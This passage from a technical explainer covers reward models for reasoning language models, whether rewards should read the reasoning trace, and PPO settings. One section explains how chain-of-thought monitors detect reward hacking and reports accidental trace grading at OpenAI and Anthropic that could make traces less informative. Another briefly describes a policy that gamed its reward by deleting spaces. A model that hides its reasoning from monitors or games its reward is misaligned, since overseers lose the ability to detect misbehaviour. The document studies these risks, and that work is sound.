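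In *Think-RM*, Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025) compare their reward model directly with a Bradley–Terry model. They had QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, judge each of 10,000 human-labelled pairs ten times. For each pair, they kept the longest judgement that agreed with the label. They discarded pairs on which all ten judgements disagreed with the label, which left 6,000 pairs. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to imitate the kept judgements, then trained it further with reinforcement learning. They trained the Bradley–Terry model on the same pairs, starting from the same Llama model.

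The reasoning model scored higher than the scalar model on RewardBench, 86.4% to 78.1%, and on RM-Bench, 75.1% to 68.3%, but led by only 1.4 points on a newer dataset similar to the training data. Six thousand pairs is also very few for training a scalar model. Chen and colleagues list a scalar model from the company Skywork that was built on a Llama model of the same size and trained on about 80,000 pairs. It scored 92.5% on RewardBench and 70.1% on RM-Bench, though they warn that its training data may overlap with the RewardBench test. More data may therefore close the gap on ordinary pairs, but the reasoning model still leads on RM-Bench.

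Reward models that reason before judging need more computation than scalar models, which generate no text. Think-RM wrote about 1,400 tokens per judgement on RewardBench and 1,800 on RM-Bench, even after reinforcement learning had shortened its reasoning on RM-Bench from 3,200 tokens with almost no loss of accuracy. Spending tokens on repeated short judgements worked less well. A model trained on people's brief explanations scored 67.8% on RM-Bench, and a majority vote over 16 of its judgements, which used about 1,500 tokens, scored 68.1%.

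Chen and colleagues didn't measure how much extra time and compute RM-R1 needs. They argue that the delay can be small, because the reward model can evaluate one batch of outputs while the policy generates the next. Even with this overlap, the developer still pays for the reward model's tokens.

### Turning verdicts into rewards

RM-R1 and Think-RM are pairwise models that pick the better of two replies, whereas PPO needs a single score for each output. A developer could compare every output for a prompt with every other, but the number of comparisons grows quickly. DeepSeek-AI sampled 16 outputs per prompt. A scalar model scores them in 16 passes, while comparing every pair takes 120 judgements, or about 170,000 tokens of reasoning at Think-RM's RewardBench average. Judging each pair in both orders doubles that. The verdicts can also be inconsistent, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating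 A, and no set of scores can reproduce such a cycle. Comparing each output with one fixed reply takes fewer judgements, but then there are only two possible rewards for the 16 outputs, one for a win and one for a loss.

Hong and colleagues found a way round this for GRPO, which rates each output against the average of the others in its group. The distance between one output's score and the group average equals the average of its differences from every output in the group, itself included:

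r_i − mean(r) = (1/G) × [(r_i − r_1) + (r_i − r_2) + … + (r_i − r_G)]

G is the size of the group. The right-hand side contains only differences, which a pairwise model can supply directly. One version of Think-RM picks the better output and rates the strength of the preference from 1 to 3. If an output beats one rival by 1 and another by 2 but loses to a third by 1, its differences add up to 2. Dividing by a group size of four puts it 0.5 above average. For the version that only names a winner, the researchers divide each win or loss by the length of the reasoning, on the assumption that longer reasoning indicates a closer call. They used groups of four, which need six comparisons per prompt. The method doesn't need individual scores, but the number of comparisons grows with the square of the group size.

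The other solution is to train a reasoning model to judge replies one at a time. The obvious way is to have it rate each reply from 0 to 10 and reward it when the preferred reply gets the higher rating. Feng and colleagues found that this works badly for small models. Their method, Dual-Weighted Reinforcement Learning, still uses the Bradley–Terry model. The reasoning model writes a critique of a single reply. The software then adds a question such as "Is this response good?" and uses the probability that the next token is "Yes" as the score.

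If the preferred reply gets an average "Yes" probability of 0.8 over several critiques and the rejected one gets 0.4, the model's probability for the human choice is 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.4), or 67%. The remaining 33% is the first weight, which sets how strongly the pair counts in the update, as in the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss. The second weight compares critiques of the same reply. If one critique of the preferred reply led to a "Yes" probability of 0.9 and another to 0.7, training makes critiques like the first more likely and critiques like the second less likely. For the rejected reply, training favors the critiques that led to lower "Yes" probabilities.

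The researchers tested it on three sets of preference pairs: a sample of Anthropic's dialogue data, a collection of complex instructions and a set of mathematics problems. These are the accuracies with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, where chance is 50%:

| Training method | Helpful and harmless | Instruction following | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, no reasoning | 67.4 | 63.4 | 80.4 |
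| Reasoning, then names a winner | 65.3 | 53.4 | 50.2 |
| Reasoning, then writes a rating | 58.7 | 50.0 | 58.4 |
| Dual-Weighted | 72.2 | 65.2 | 84.2 |

The critiques are capped at 1,000 tokens, so scoring 16 outputs would take at most 16,000 tokens. Having critiques was not enough to produce the gain. With a smaller Llama model, adding ready-made critiques to a Bradley–Terry model's input raised accuracy by about a point at best, while training the critiques raised it by 1.3 to 4.4 points.

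The second row is a problem for RM-R1, which uses that kind of training. Feng and colleagues also tested the published 7-billion-parameter RM-R1, which got 62.7%, 52.2% and 55.0%, well below a plain Bradley–Terry model of the same size. Further training on each dataset left the first two figures unchanged and raised the third only to 55.9%, so unfamiliar data does not seem to explain the gap. The researchers conclude that treating preference as ordinary text generation discards useful structure. That may be right, but some of the gap probably has other causes. Small models often break the required output format, and the researchers' pairwise prompt left out the rubric instructions that RM-R1 relies on. The near-chance score on mathematics is also suspicious, because the model got 67% on the mathematics in RM-Bench. Model size matters too. In Chen and colleagues' own results, larger models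 gained more from reasoning, and the same 7-billion-parameter version averaged 73.9, behind the 77.5 of Skywork's scalar model. For a small reward model, Bradley–Terry without reasoning is still a sensible default.

### What the benchmarks leave out

A reward model benchmark measures accuracy on a fixed set of preference pairs, but during training the policy's outputs keep shifting toward whatever raises the score. A reward model can do well on the benchmark and still make errors that training will teach the policy to exploit. A more direct test is to train a policy with each reward model and compare the policies.

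Hong and colleagues trained policies with different reward models on a small scale, using 3,000 prompts from Anthropic's dialogue data and GPT-4 as the judge. Before training, the policy won 24.5% of comparisons with a reference model, after an adjustment for length. Training with the Bradley–Terry model raised this to 27.5%. The two versions of Think-RM raised it to 31.6% and 31.9%, and reward models that wrote only short explanations raised it to 31.9% and 31.7%. Think-RM's lead of about 7 points on RM-Bench did not appear in these win rates. Without the length adjustment, one version of Think-RM was clearly ahead at 47.2%, but its policy's answers were 23% longer than those of the Bradley–Terry policy.

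The researchers attribute this result to easy prompts, and the two kinds of reasoning model did have nearly the same accuracy on that dataset, 65.0% and 64.4%. Harder prompts might show a difference. The 4-point gain over Bradley–Terry is also hard to interpret, because the experiment changed both the reward model and the way its output entered the update.

The benchmark pairs also look little like what a reasoning model produces, because they consist of finished replies without the long traces that may precede them. They don't cover agents, which are models that use tools to carry out a task over many steps. *Exploring Reasoning Reward Model for Agents* (2026) describes reasoning reward models for agents as under-explored and says existing methods only give each step a score. Many reasoning and agent outputs would also be too long to use. RM-R1's training limited the prompt and both replies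 to a total of 4,096 tokens, an eighth of the maximum length of a single DeepSeek-R1 output.

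## Whether the reward model should read the reasoning trace

A reasoning model writes a reasoning trace and a final answer, and developers must decide whether the reward model should read both. In answer-only scoring, the reward model reads the prompt and the final answer, while in whole-output scoring it also reads the trace. Developers of conventional models didn't face this decision because those models' entire output is the answer.

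### How an answer-only reward shapes the trace

Training still changes the trace when the reward model scores only the answer. Suppose the policy receives the message from the nervous speaker and writes two outputs. In the first, it reasons in a 300-token trace that the user is panicking and has time to work on only one or two points before tomorrow, so it writes the warm 64-token reply. In the second, it lists standard tips on public speaking in the trace, then writes the brisk reply. The reward model reads only the replies and scores them 1.2 and 0.4. The average is 0.8, so the first output is 0.4 above average and the second is 0.4 below.

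In GRPO, every token of an output gets the same advantage, so the update raises the probability of all 364 tokens in the first output, 300 of which (82%) belong to a trace that the reward model never read. The policy becomes more likely to start its reasoning by considering the user's state of mind. It also becomes slightly more likely to repeat anything useless in that trace, such as a digression about famous orators. Over many outputs, such digressions should appear about equally often in good and bad ones, so most of their effect cancels. PPO normally trains on the trace too, but its value model lets the advantage vary from token to token.

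*Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA's report on an open reasoning model, describes this indirect effect on a large scale. NVIDIA used a reasoning reward model that compared only final answers, but outputs still grew longer quickly during training, mostly in the traces. NVIDIA doesn't count this as reward hacking, since the reward model never received the extra text. It compares the growth to that of DeepSeek-R1, where longer reasoning earned better rewards, but adds that prompts used for preference training usually don't need much reasoning.

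NVIDIA's remedy made the reward depend on the length of the trace but not on its content. The policy writes 16 outputs for each prompt, and each trace gets a weight:

w = 1 − (length − shortest) / (longest − shortest)

The software subtracts the group's average weight from each trace's weight and adds half of the result to the trace's reward. In a group of four traces with 400, 600, 1,000 and 1,400 tokens, the weights are 1, 0.8, 0.4 and 0, and their average is 0.55. The shortest trace gains 0.225 and the longest loses 0.275. This half-point difference is small on a quality scale from 1 to 5, so a clearly better answer still gets the higher reward. A hard prompt that makes every trace long does not penalize the policy overall, because the software compares traces only within the group.

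The same treatment applies separately to answer lengths. The output with the shortest trace and the output with the shortest answer can each earn a further 0.5, but only if their quality scores are in the top fifth of the group. Verbosity fell by 30% during training, with no loss of accuracy.

The problem recurred in a later, smaller model from the same family. *Nemotron 3.5 Bolt E4B 4GB* (2026) reports that both traces and answers grew much longer during reinforcement learning. Stronger length penalties controlled this. Accuracy improved when the developers alternately tightened and loosened the length controls instead of keeping them strict throughout.

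### What developers chose

DeepSeek-AI used both kinds of scoring in one model. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the company scored helpfulness on the answer alone to interfere as little as possible with the reasoning. It scored safety on the whole output to catch risks, biases or harmful content anywhere in it.

On every kind of prompt, DeepSeek-AI also rewarded DeepSeek-R1 for keeping its trace in the target language, because DeepSeek-R1-Zero had sometimes mixed English and Chinese in a single trace. The reward equaled the share of words in the trace that were in the target language, so a trace with 950 such words out of 1,000 earned 0.95. This made the model perform slightly worse, but DeepSeek-AI accepted the loss because people prefer traces they can read.

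When the South Korean company NAVER Cloud trained its first reasoning model, the reward model scored only the response. According to *HyperCLOVA X THINK* (2025), this left the policy free to develop its own ways of reasoning. The reward model had learned to score outputs without traces. The preference training used GRPO, so the scores presumably still reinforced the traces, as in the example of the nervous speaker.

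NAVER's next reasoning model went further. *HyperCLOVA X 32B Think* (2026) reports that preference training used only the final responses for both the reward model and the policy. For the nervous speaker, the update would then apply to the 64 tokens of the reply and skip the 300 tokens of reasoning before it. This protects the reasoning that the model learned from checkable problems, but the policy gets direct credit only for its reply, not for noticing the panic. NAVER doesn't compare the two approaches, so its reports don't show how large this drawback is.

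Answer-only scoring also appears in research on AI feedback. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), one model proposes a solution and another criticises it. Each model first reasons in a trace that neither the judge nor its opponent sees. The judge votes eight times, and each model's reward is its share of the votes. The trace directly affects the reward only through its format, because a model that doesn't produce a valid trace gets −1 regardless of the votes.

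DeepSeek-AI's newer models are harder to classify. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that the company stopped using scalar reward models for tasks that are hard to check. The policy itself now acts as the judge, using rubrics, and reinforcement learning improves both its judging and its answers. The report says this judge evaluates "policy trajectories". In reinforcement learning, a trajectory usually means everything the policy did, which would include the trace. However, the report doesn't specify what text the judge receives. The length of the trace affects the reward either way, because the company sets different length penalties for different levels of reasoning effort.

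All of these developers influenced the trace in some way. Even those that did not show its content to the reward model usually shaped its format, language or length at some stage of training. A program can measure these properties by counting, without judging whether the reasoning is good.

### Reasons to score only the answer

A reasoning trace is useful mainly because it improves the answer the user asked for. If a reward model trained on polished replies penalises false starts in the trace, training may remove habits that help the policy catch mistakes. Rewarding only the answer avoids this, because a messy trace doesn't lower the reward for a good answer.

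Developers could train a reward model on traces instead of final replies. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) describes a scalar reward model that reads only the trace. It reached 88.6% accuracy on validation data, and the researchers used it to choose among several outputs for the same problem. So a reward model can learn to rank traces, at least when labels are available.

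People can hardly supply preference labels for long reasoning traces. A labeller would have to spend about two hours reading a pair of 20,000-token traces, remember the first while reading the second, and judge whether an abandoned attempt was a waste of time or a sensible thing to rule out. Without such labels, developers also have little to check an AI judge against.

### Reasons to read the trace

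The safety argument for letting the reward model read the trace depends on whether users can see the trace. A model may work through harmful details in its trace and then refuse the dangerous request in its final answer. People who run DeepSeek-R1 can read its traces, so harmful content in them can reach users. The argument is weaker for a company that hides its traces, as OpenAI does.

Another argument is that answer-only scores are too coarse. If two answers get nearly the same score, the pair provides almost no training signal, even when the model considered what the user needed in one trace and reached a decent answer by luck in the other. A low score also doesn't show which step went wrong. In mathematics, developers can use a process reward model, which scores each step. This is harder for open-ended requests, which have no single correct path and few steps that anyone can check in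 isolation.

Adding the trace to the reward model's input would solve only part of this problem. The reward model could then give different scores to two outputs with equally good answers. But it would still produce one number for the whole output, which doesn't identify the faulty step, and GRPO would still apply that number to every token.

Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Better Thinking for LLM Preference Alignment*, tried to separate such outputs without asking anyone to label traces. They gave GPT-4o ordinary preference pairs and had it infer a checklist of what made the preferred response better. For the nervous speaker, the list might include acknowledging the panic and limiting the advice to what someone can do by tomorrow. During training, a conventional reward model scores the answer, and a separate judge rates how well the trace deals with each item as 2, 4, 6, 8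 or 10. The software averages these ratings, subtracts 6, divides by 4 and sets any negative result to zero.

Good traces tend to come with good answers, so adding this checklist score directly would partly reward the same thing twice. The researchers therefore subtract the part that the answer's score already predicts:

bonus = max(c − αs, 0)

Here c is the checklist score, s is the answer's score on a scale from 0 to 1, and α is a running average of the ratio between them. Suppose α is 0.5 and two answers both score 0.6. One trace averages 8 on its checklist, so c is 0.5 and the bonus is 0.5 − 0.3, or 0.2. The other averages 6.5, so c is 0.125 and there is no bonus. The bonus therefore pushes training toward the first output. A multiplier sets how much the bonus counts in the total reward.

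The team trained five models of 3 to 8 billion parameters and had GPT-4.1 compare the results on three sets of prompts. In all five cases, models trained with the bonus beat those trained without it, by an average margin (percentage of wins minus percentage of losses) of 7.7 to 10.9 points. Subtracting the predictable part also worked better than adding the raw checklist score, by 1.7 to 8.8 points.

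This is reasonable evidence that a trace score can improve the answers of small models. But the five were conventional models that learned to put their reasoning between tags, and their traces were probably far shorter than those of a large reasoning model. Liu and colleagues also support their method by showing that checklist scores vary widely among outputs with similar answer scores. GPT-4o assigned both sets of scores, so some of that variation may be noise in its ratings. A trace can also mention a consideration that the answer ignores. The answer's score limits how much reward the policy can gain this way, but a long training run would test that limit more severely than these experiments did.

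### Accidental grading at OpenAI and Anthropic

Some developers avoid scoring traces so that the traces stay useful for monitoring. OpenAI uses automated monitors that read its models' traces to detect reward hacking and other misbehaviour. This works only if the traces remain legible and informative about what the model is doing. A reward that depends on a trace's content could make the trace less informative, so OpenAI aims not to put strong direct training pressure on traces.

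In May 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had accidentally broken this rule. A new automated system for checking its training runs found that judges had seen the traces in some of the reinforcement learning for GPT-5.4 Thinking, for the Instant models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4, and for two mini models. The company found no clear sign that the traces had become less useful for monitoring, but said it could not rule out effects that are harder to measure.

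Redwood Research, an AI safety group that saw a draft of OpenAI's report, sets out the evidence in *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*. OpenAI compared judges that could see the trace with judges that could not, and found no easily measured difference in their scores. Its measure of how useful the traces were for monitoring also stayed fairly constant during the affected training. For GPT-5.4 Instant, OpenAI repeated the training and again found no effect on that measure. It also described experiments on how much grading it takes to change a trace. All but one of these exposed more outputs to grading than any released model's training had, and the properties OpenAI tested did not change substantially.

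The reviewer mostly agreed with OpenAI and wrote that the evidence removed about 80% of the concern the news would otherwise have caused. The remaining doubt is mainly about scale. The affected judge scored only 1.5% of the outputs for GPT-5.4 Thinking, and OpenAI's comparison could not rule out that seeing the trace changed 1% of that judge's scores. Together these make up only 0.015% of the outputs, but if the whole run involved ten trillion tokens, which is the reviewer's guess, that would be 1.5 billion tokens, which may be more than most published experiments on the subject have used. Rare features of a trace may also respond to training differently from the common ones that OpenAI measured.

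Redwood's verdict also depends on trusting OpenAI. OpenAI added answers to the most important questions after seeing the review, but it still supported some claims with evidence it did not share. The reviewer said the post would not convince a reader who assumed OpenAI had reported its evidence selectively.

Anthropic had disclosed a larger exposure in April 2026, in a risk report on its model Claude Mythos Preview. A technical error gave the code that calculates rewards access to the traces in about 8% of training episodes. These episodes covered operating a computer through its graphical interface, office tasks and a small set of science and engineering problems. The code sometimes included preference models, so some episodes received unintended whole-output preference scoring. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

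Anthropic says it doesn't know whether the error significantly changed the reasoning of Claude Mythos Preview. One of its tests is mildly reassuring. When Anthropic replaced the model's traces on mathematics problems with paraphrases, the model solved the problems just as well, so it was apparently relying on the readable meaning of the text. But the test covered only mathematics, which may not have been among the affected areas, and it doesn't show whether the traces leave anything out.

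Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* criticizes the company's processes more than the likely damage. An earlier error had exposed traces from Opus 4.6, though in fewer than 0.01% of samples. The article estimates that someone could have noticed the larger problem in a few hours, and that one person could have set up a process to catch such errors reliably in a couple of weeks. It suggests a simple test that any developer could run by changing only the trace and checking whether the reward changes.

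Redwood doubts that accidental grading is the main influence on these companies' traces. Ryan Greenblatt, one of its researchers, guesses that Anthropic's models put less of their reasoning into their traces than OpenAI's do, and that training on visible outputs is a larger cause than accidental grading. A model doesn't separate its trace sharply from its answer, so what it learns about writing answers can carry over to its traces. Later models can also inherit these habits when developers train them on earlier models' outputs. Even NAVER's method of leaving traces out of preference training may not fully prevent this carry-over, because the same network writes both.

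## Running PPO with its standard settings

PPO updates the policy using the single score that the reward model gives each output. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues at OpenAI introduced PPO in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) and tested it on simulated robots and Atari games. Two years later, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* applied it to a language model that wrote 24-token continuations of book excerpts.

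OpenAI then used PPO to train models to summarise Reddit posts in fewer than 48 tokens, as *Learning to summarize from human feedback* describes, and later to train InstructGPT. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2024) reproduces the Reddit project with open models and documents more than 20 details that OpenAI's papers had left out or mentioned only briefly. The open models' summaries had at most 53 tokens. These projects show how PPO worked on short answers, before reasoning models.

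### The four models

PPO needs four models in memory:

- The policy writes the outputs.
- The reference model, usually a frozen copy of the SFT model, shows how far the policy has moved.
- The reward model, also frozen, scores finished outputs.
- The value model predicts, before each token, the reward that the output will finally receive.

Training changes only the policy and the value model. For the largest version of InstructGPT, the policy and reference model had 175 billion parameters each, and the reward and value models had 6 billion each, for a total of 362 billion. OpenAI kept the reward and value models small partly because larger reward models trained less stably, which made them worse starting points for a value model. Even on machines with eight H100 chips, Huang and colleagues had to move the reference and reward models out of the chips' memory when training their 6.9-billion-parameter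 models.

### Sampling and scoring

Each iteration starts with a batch of prompts, 512 for both InstructGPT and the open reproduction, and the policy generates an output for each. In the reproduction, the software always generates 53 tokens and then discards everything after the first end token, which marks where the output stops.

The reward model then scores the output at the end token. For one summary, it produced −4.87 at the first token and 0.24 at the closing question mark, but only the 0.65 at the end token counted.

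An output without an end token has no valid score, so Huang and colleagues give it −1, as they suspect OpenAI did. They had shifted the scores so that human-written summaries averaged 0, so −1 penalizes a model for failing to finish in time, unless the finished summary would have scored even lower. In one of their examples, a finished summary from an SFT model scored −3.4, so it would have scored higher without an end token.

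### The KL penalty

PPO for RLHF doesn't maximise the reward model's score alone. It maximises the average, over prompts and the policy's outputs, of

r(x, y) − β ln( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) )

Here x is the prompt, y is the output and r(x, y) is the reward model's score. π(y | x) and π_ref(y | x) are the probabilities that the policy and the reference model assign to the output. The logarithm of their ratio, averaged over the policy's outputs, is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much the two models differ. β, the KL coefficient, sets the size of the penalty for that difference.

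An output's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the logarithm splits into one term per token. This lets the software charge each token separately:

R_t = −β ln( π(y_t) / π_ref(y_t) ), plus r(x, y) if t is the last token

R_t is the reward at token t, and both probabilities depend on the prompt and the tokens before y_t. If the reference model gives a token a probability of 10% and the policy gives it 30%, the logarithm of their ratio is log 3, or about 1.1, so with β = 0.05 the reward falls by 0.055. The reward rises slightly for a token that the policy has made less likely, but on average the reductions outweigh the increases.

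*Learning to summarize from human feedback* gives two reasons for the penalty. The penalty encourages the policy to keep trying varied outputs instead of settling on one kind, and it keeps the outputs similar to those the reward model saw in training. In the 2019 experiments on book excerpts, the labellers judged only style, so the penalty also served to keep the text coherent and on topic.

### Values and advantages

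PPO next compares the value model's predictions with what happened to work out each token's advantage, using generalised advantage estimation (GAE). Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, developed this method for simulated robots. The first step is to calculate how much the outlook changed at each token:

δ_t = R_t + γV_{t+1} − V_t

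V_t is the prediction just before token t, and V_{t+1} is the prediction just after it, which is zero once the output has ended. γ is the discount, which makes later rewards count for less if it is below 1. The advantage adds up the changes from that token onwards, giving less weight to those further ahead:

A_t = δ_t + γλδ_{t+1} + (γλ)²δ_{t+2} + … + (γλ)^(T−t)δ_T

T is the position of the last token, and λ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how quickly the weights shrink.

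Suppose an output has four tokens and a final reward of 1, with no KL penalty and no discount (γ = 1). The value model predicts 0.5, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8 just before each token in turn. The first token leaves the prediction at 0.5, so its δ is 0. The second token raises the prediction by 0.1 and the third by 0.2, so their δs are 0.1 and 0.2. The last token's δ is also 0.2, because the reward of 1 is 0.2 more than the prediction of 0.8.

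The advantages are easiest to calculate backwards, adding 0.95 times the next token's advantage to each δ. The last token's advantage is 0.2. The third token's is 0.2 + 0.95 × 0.2 = 0.39, the second's is 0.1 + 0.95 × 0.39 = 0.47, and the first's is 0 + 0.95 × 0.47 = 0.45.

| Token | Prediction before it | δ, or advantage with λ = 0 | Advantage with λ = 0.95 | Advantage with λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
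| 1 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.45 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.47 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.39 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.2 |

With λ = 1, each advantage is the final reward minus the prediction. This is right on average even if the value model is poor, but it is noisy because a token gets credit or blame for everything that happens after it. With λ = 0, the advantage depends only on the change at that token. This is less noisy, but any error in the predictions directly affects the update. In the example, the first token gets no credit because the value model predicted 0.5 both before and after it.

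Values of λ between 0 and 1 are a compromise between bias and noise. Schulman and colleagues point out that bias, or systematic error, is the worse problem, because more data averages out noise but not bias. They also show that λ below 1 adds bias only when the value model is inaccurate.

### Updating the policy and the value model

Before the update, the software usually rescales the advantages so that they have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The size of the update then depends less on the scale of the reward model's scores. PPO next changes the policy to maximise the average, over all tokens in the batch, of

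min( ρ_t A_t, clip(ρ_t, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A_t )

where ρ_t = π_new(y_t) / π_old(y_t)

π_old is the policy that wrote the batch, and π_new is the policy as the update changes it. Their ratio, ρ_t, starts at 1. The clip function replaces a ratio outside the allowed range with the nearest limit. With the usual clip range, ε = 0.2, those limits are 0.8 and 1.2.

Suppose the first token in the example had a probability of 30% when the policy generated it. Its advantage is positive, so raising its probability improves the objective, but only up to 36%, because the clipped term is constant beyond that. If the advantage were negative, lowering the probability would improve the objective only down to 24%. Changes made for other tokens can still push this token's probability past these limits. If they lowered it to 21% despite its positive advantage, the minimum would be the unclipped term, so raising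 the probability would still improve the objective.

The clip range limits how much the policy changes in each iteration, but not over the whole run. A token's probability could almost triple in six iterations, since 1.2⁶ is about 3, and InstructGPT's training had about 500 iterations. Only the KL penalty keeps the policy close to its starting point.

The first update on a new batch needs no clipping, because the old and new policies are still identical. Clipping matters when developers use the same batch for several updates so that they don't have to generate new outputs each time. OpenAI split each InstructGPT batch into eight parts and used each part once. Huang and colleagues made four passes over the whole batch. They also switched off dropout, a technique that randomly disables parts of a network during training, because it would change the probabilities even when the policy hadn't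 changed.

The value model learns from the same batch. Its loss is the squared difference between each prediction and its target, the old prediction plus the unscaled advantage. In the example, the targets are about 0.95, 0.97, 0.99 and 1.00, so all four predictions should rise. Some implementations, including the one in *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024), instead use the total reward that followed each token as the target, which would make every target in the example 1. The next iteration starts with new prompts and the updated policy.

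### The usual settings and where they came from

| Setting | InstructGPT | Huang and colleagues | Reason | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ | Not stated | 0.95 | Reduces noise in the advantages | Robot control |
| Discount, γ | 1 | 1 | Gives the final score full value at every token | Language-model work from 2019; robot tasks often used 0.99 |
| Clip range, ε | 0.2 | 0.2 | Keeps each update small | Robot control |
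| KL coefficient, β | 0.02 | 0.05 | Keeps the policy near the reference model | Tests on language models |
| Policy learning rate | Chosen by testing | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | Avoids unstable training | Trial and error for each model |
| Value learning rate | 9 × 10⁻⁶, or 5 × 10⁻⁶ for the largest policy | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | Lets predictions keep up with the policy | Trial and error for each model |
| Value model's starting point | Reward model | Reward model | Gives more useful advantages early on | OpenAI's work on summaries |

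The clip range of 0.2 comes from a small experiment. Schulman and colleagues tried three values on seven simulated robot tasks, with three runs of each. On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result on each task scores 1, a range of 0.1 averaged 0.76, 0.2 averaged 0.82 and 0.3 averaged 0.70. Without clipping or a KL penalty, the average was −0.39. The policies were networks with two layers of 64 units. These results are good evidence that some limit on policy updates helps, but weak evidence that 0.2 is best for a language model.

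The usual λ has a similar history. In the 2015 experiments, values between 0.9 and 0.99 generally worked best, and the PPO paper used 0.95 for robots and Atari games. OpenAI kept 0.95 for its Reddit summaries, and later work adopted it. For instance, *REBEL* (2024) used the same λ, discount, clip range and KL coefficient as the open reproduction when it compared a new algorithm with PPO on that summarisation task.

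When OpenAI tested KL coefficients for InstructGPT, human ratings were best at around 0.01 to 0.02, and both 0 and 2 gave poor results. The best value also depends on the reward model. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* normally used 0.05, but lowered it to 0.0325 for reward models with 70 billion parameters. Smaller reward models did not benefit from the lower value, perhaps because their scores become unreliable sooner as the policy moves away from the reference model.

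In the 2019 experiments, runs with the same coefficient β sometimes ended with quite different divergences from the reference model. OpenAI therefore adjusted β during some runs, by up to 2% at a time, to hold the divergence near a target. Most later implementations went back to a fixed value.

The penalty can also be too weak to prevent bad results. In two of the reproduction's runs with 1-billion-parameter models, the KL divergence reached about 50 and 85, so at β = 0.05 the penalty subtracted about 2.5 and 4.3 points from the reward. The policies still achieved a higher net reward by leaving out the spaces between words. With GPT-3.5 as the judge, their summaries beat human-written ones less than 20% of the time.

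Learning rates set how far each update moves a model's parameters, and developers have mostly found them by trial and error. Ouyang and colleagues tried policy learning rates from 2.55 × 10⁻⁶ to 2.55 × 10⁻⁵ on their two smaller models. Without added pretraining text, training broke down in every run above about 8 × 10⁻⁶. Huang and colleagues avoided such searches by using one rate, 3 × 10⁻⁶, for SFT, the reward model and PPO. GPT-3.5 rated summaries from their best model above human-written ones nearly 80% of the time, so short-answer PPO evidently doesn't need a separately tuned rate for each stage.

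The value model starts as a copy of the reward model because both read text and output a number. Huang and colleagues say this starting point gives the policy better updates early in training. OpenAI kept the value model separate from the policy so that training the value model early on would not damage the policy's language ability.

### Which settings assume short outputs

The choice of λ depends most on output length. With no discount and λ = 0.95, a token's advantage mainly reflects changes in the next 20 tokens or so. When PPO calculates the first token's advantage, the change at the last token is weighted at 31% in a 24-token output, 7% in a 53-token summary, and practically zero at InstructGPT's limit of about 1,000 tokens. In long outputs, whether the first token gets the right credit therefore depends almost entirely on whether the value model's predictions change at the right moments.

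The robots' episodes lasted up to 2,000 steps, but walking robots received a reward at every step, so useful feedback always came soon after an action. Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, note that adding up so many rewards gives a noisy total, which is why robot training needed a λ below 1. A language model gets one score at the end, so a λ below 1 has less of this noise to remove and does more harm by weakening the signal.

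Starting the value model from the reward model also works better for short outputs than for long ones, because the reward model's scores before the end token predict the final reward poorly. In the summary that began at −4.87 and ended at 0.65, the first prediction would have been more than five points too low. Training can correct such errors, and the 53-token experiments succeeded despite them, but a long trace has many more positions to correct. Yuan and colleagues attribute PPO's failure on long reasoning traces to this starting point and to λ.

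The right KL coefficient depends on output length because the KL penalty adds up over every token, while the reward model gives only one score per output. If the penalty averages 0.05 per token before it is multiplied by β, then with β = 0.05 the total is about 0.13 for a 53-token summary and about 82 for an output at DeepSeek-R1's limit of 32,768 tokens. The second total is far larger than the differences between typical reward scores. The penalty of −1 for a missing end token also makes sense only if a good output can finish within the limit.

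The other settings depend less directly on length. A discount of 1 suits long outputs at least as well as short ones. With the 0.99 discount used for robots, the final score would lose about 40% of its value by the first token of even a 53-token summary. *Segmental Advantage Estimation* (2026) uses a discount of 1 for reasoning tasks and describes it as common practice. The clip range applies to one token at a time, so its formula doesn't include the length of the output.

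Some developers have since moved away from the old settings even for short answers. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) trained on Anthropic's dialogue data with responses of up to 256 tokens. It kept the clip range of 0.2 but used λ = 1 and a KL coefficient of only 0.001. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) also sets λ to 1 and removes the KL penalty. In *Le Critique* (2026), the value model starts as a copy of the untrained policy with a new output layer and is trained for 20 steps before reinforcement learning begins. But the PPO example in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) still uses the older λ of 0.95, initial KL coefficient of 0.05 and four passes over each batch. A developer who copied it for a reasoning model would be using settings designed for summaries of about 50 tokens.

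## Adjusting PPO for long reasoning traces

When Yuan and colleagues at ByteDance trained a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model with PPO's usual settings, its accuracy on competition mathematics fell from the start and its outputs became much shorter. The reward came from a rule that compared the final answer with the correct one, which didn't favour short outputs. The researchers therefore examined the advantages that PPO assigned to each token and found two faults, one in how the value model was initialized and one in the setting of λ. The KL penalty is a third problem for developers who keep it, but the researchers had switched it off.

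### The value model's starting point

The first fault comes from initializing the value model as a copy of a reward model. Reward models tend to give low scores to incomplete text, so the copy predicts a low value halfway through a good solution, even though the correct prediction is high.

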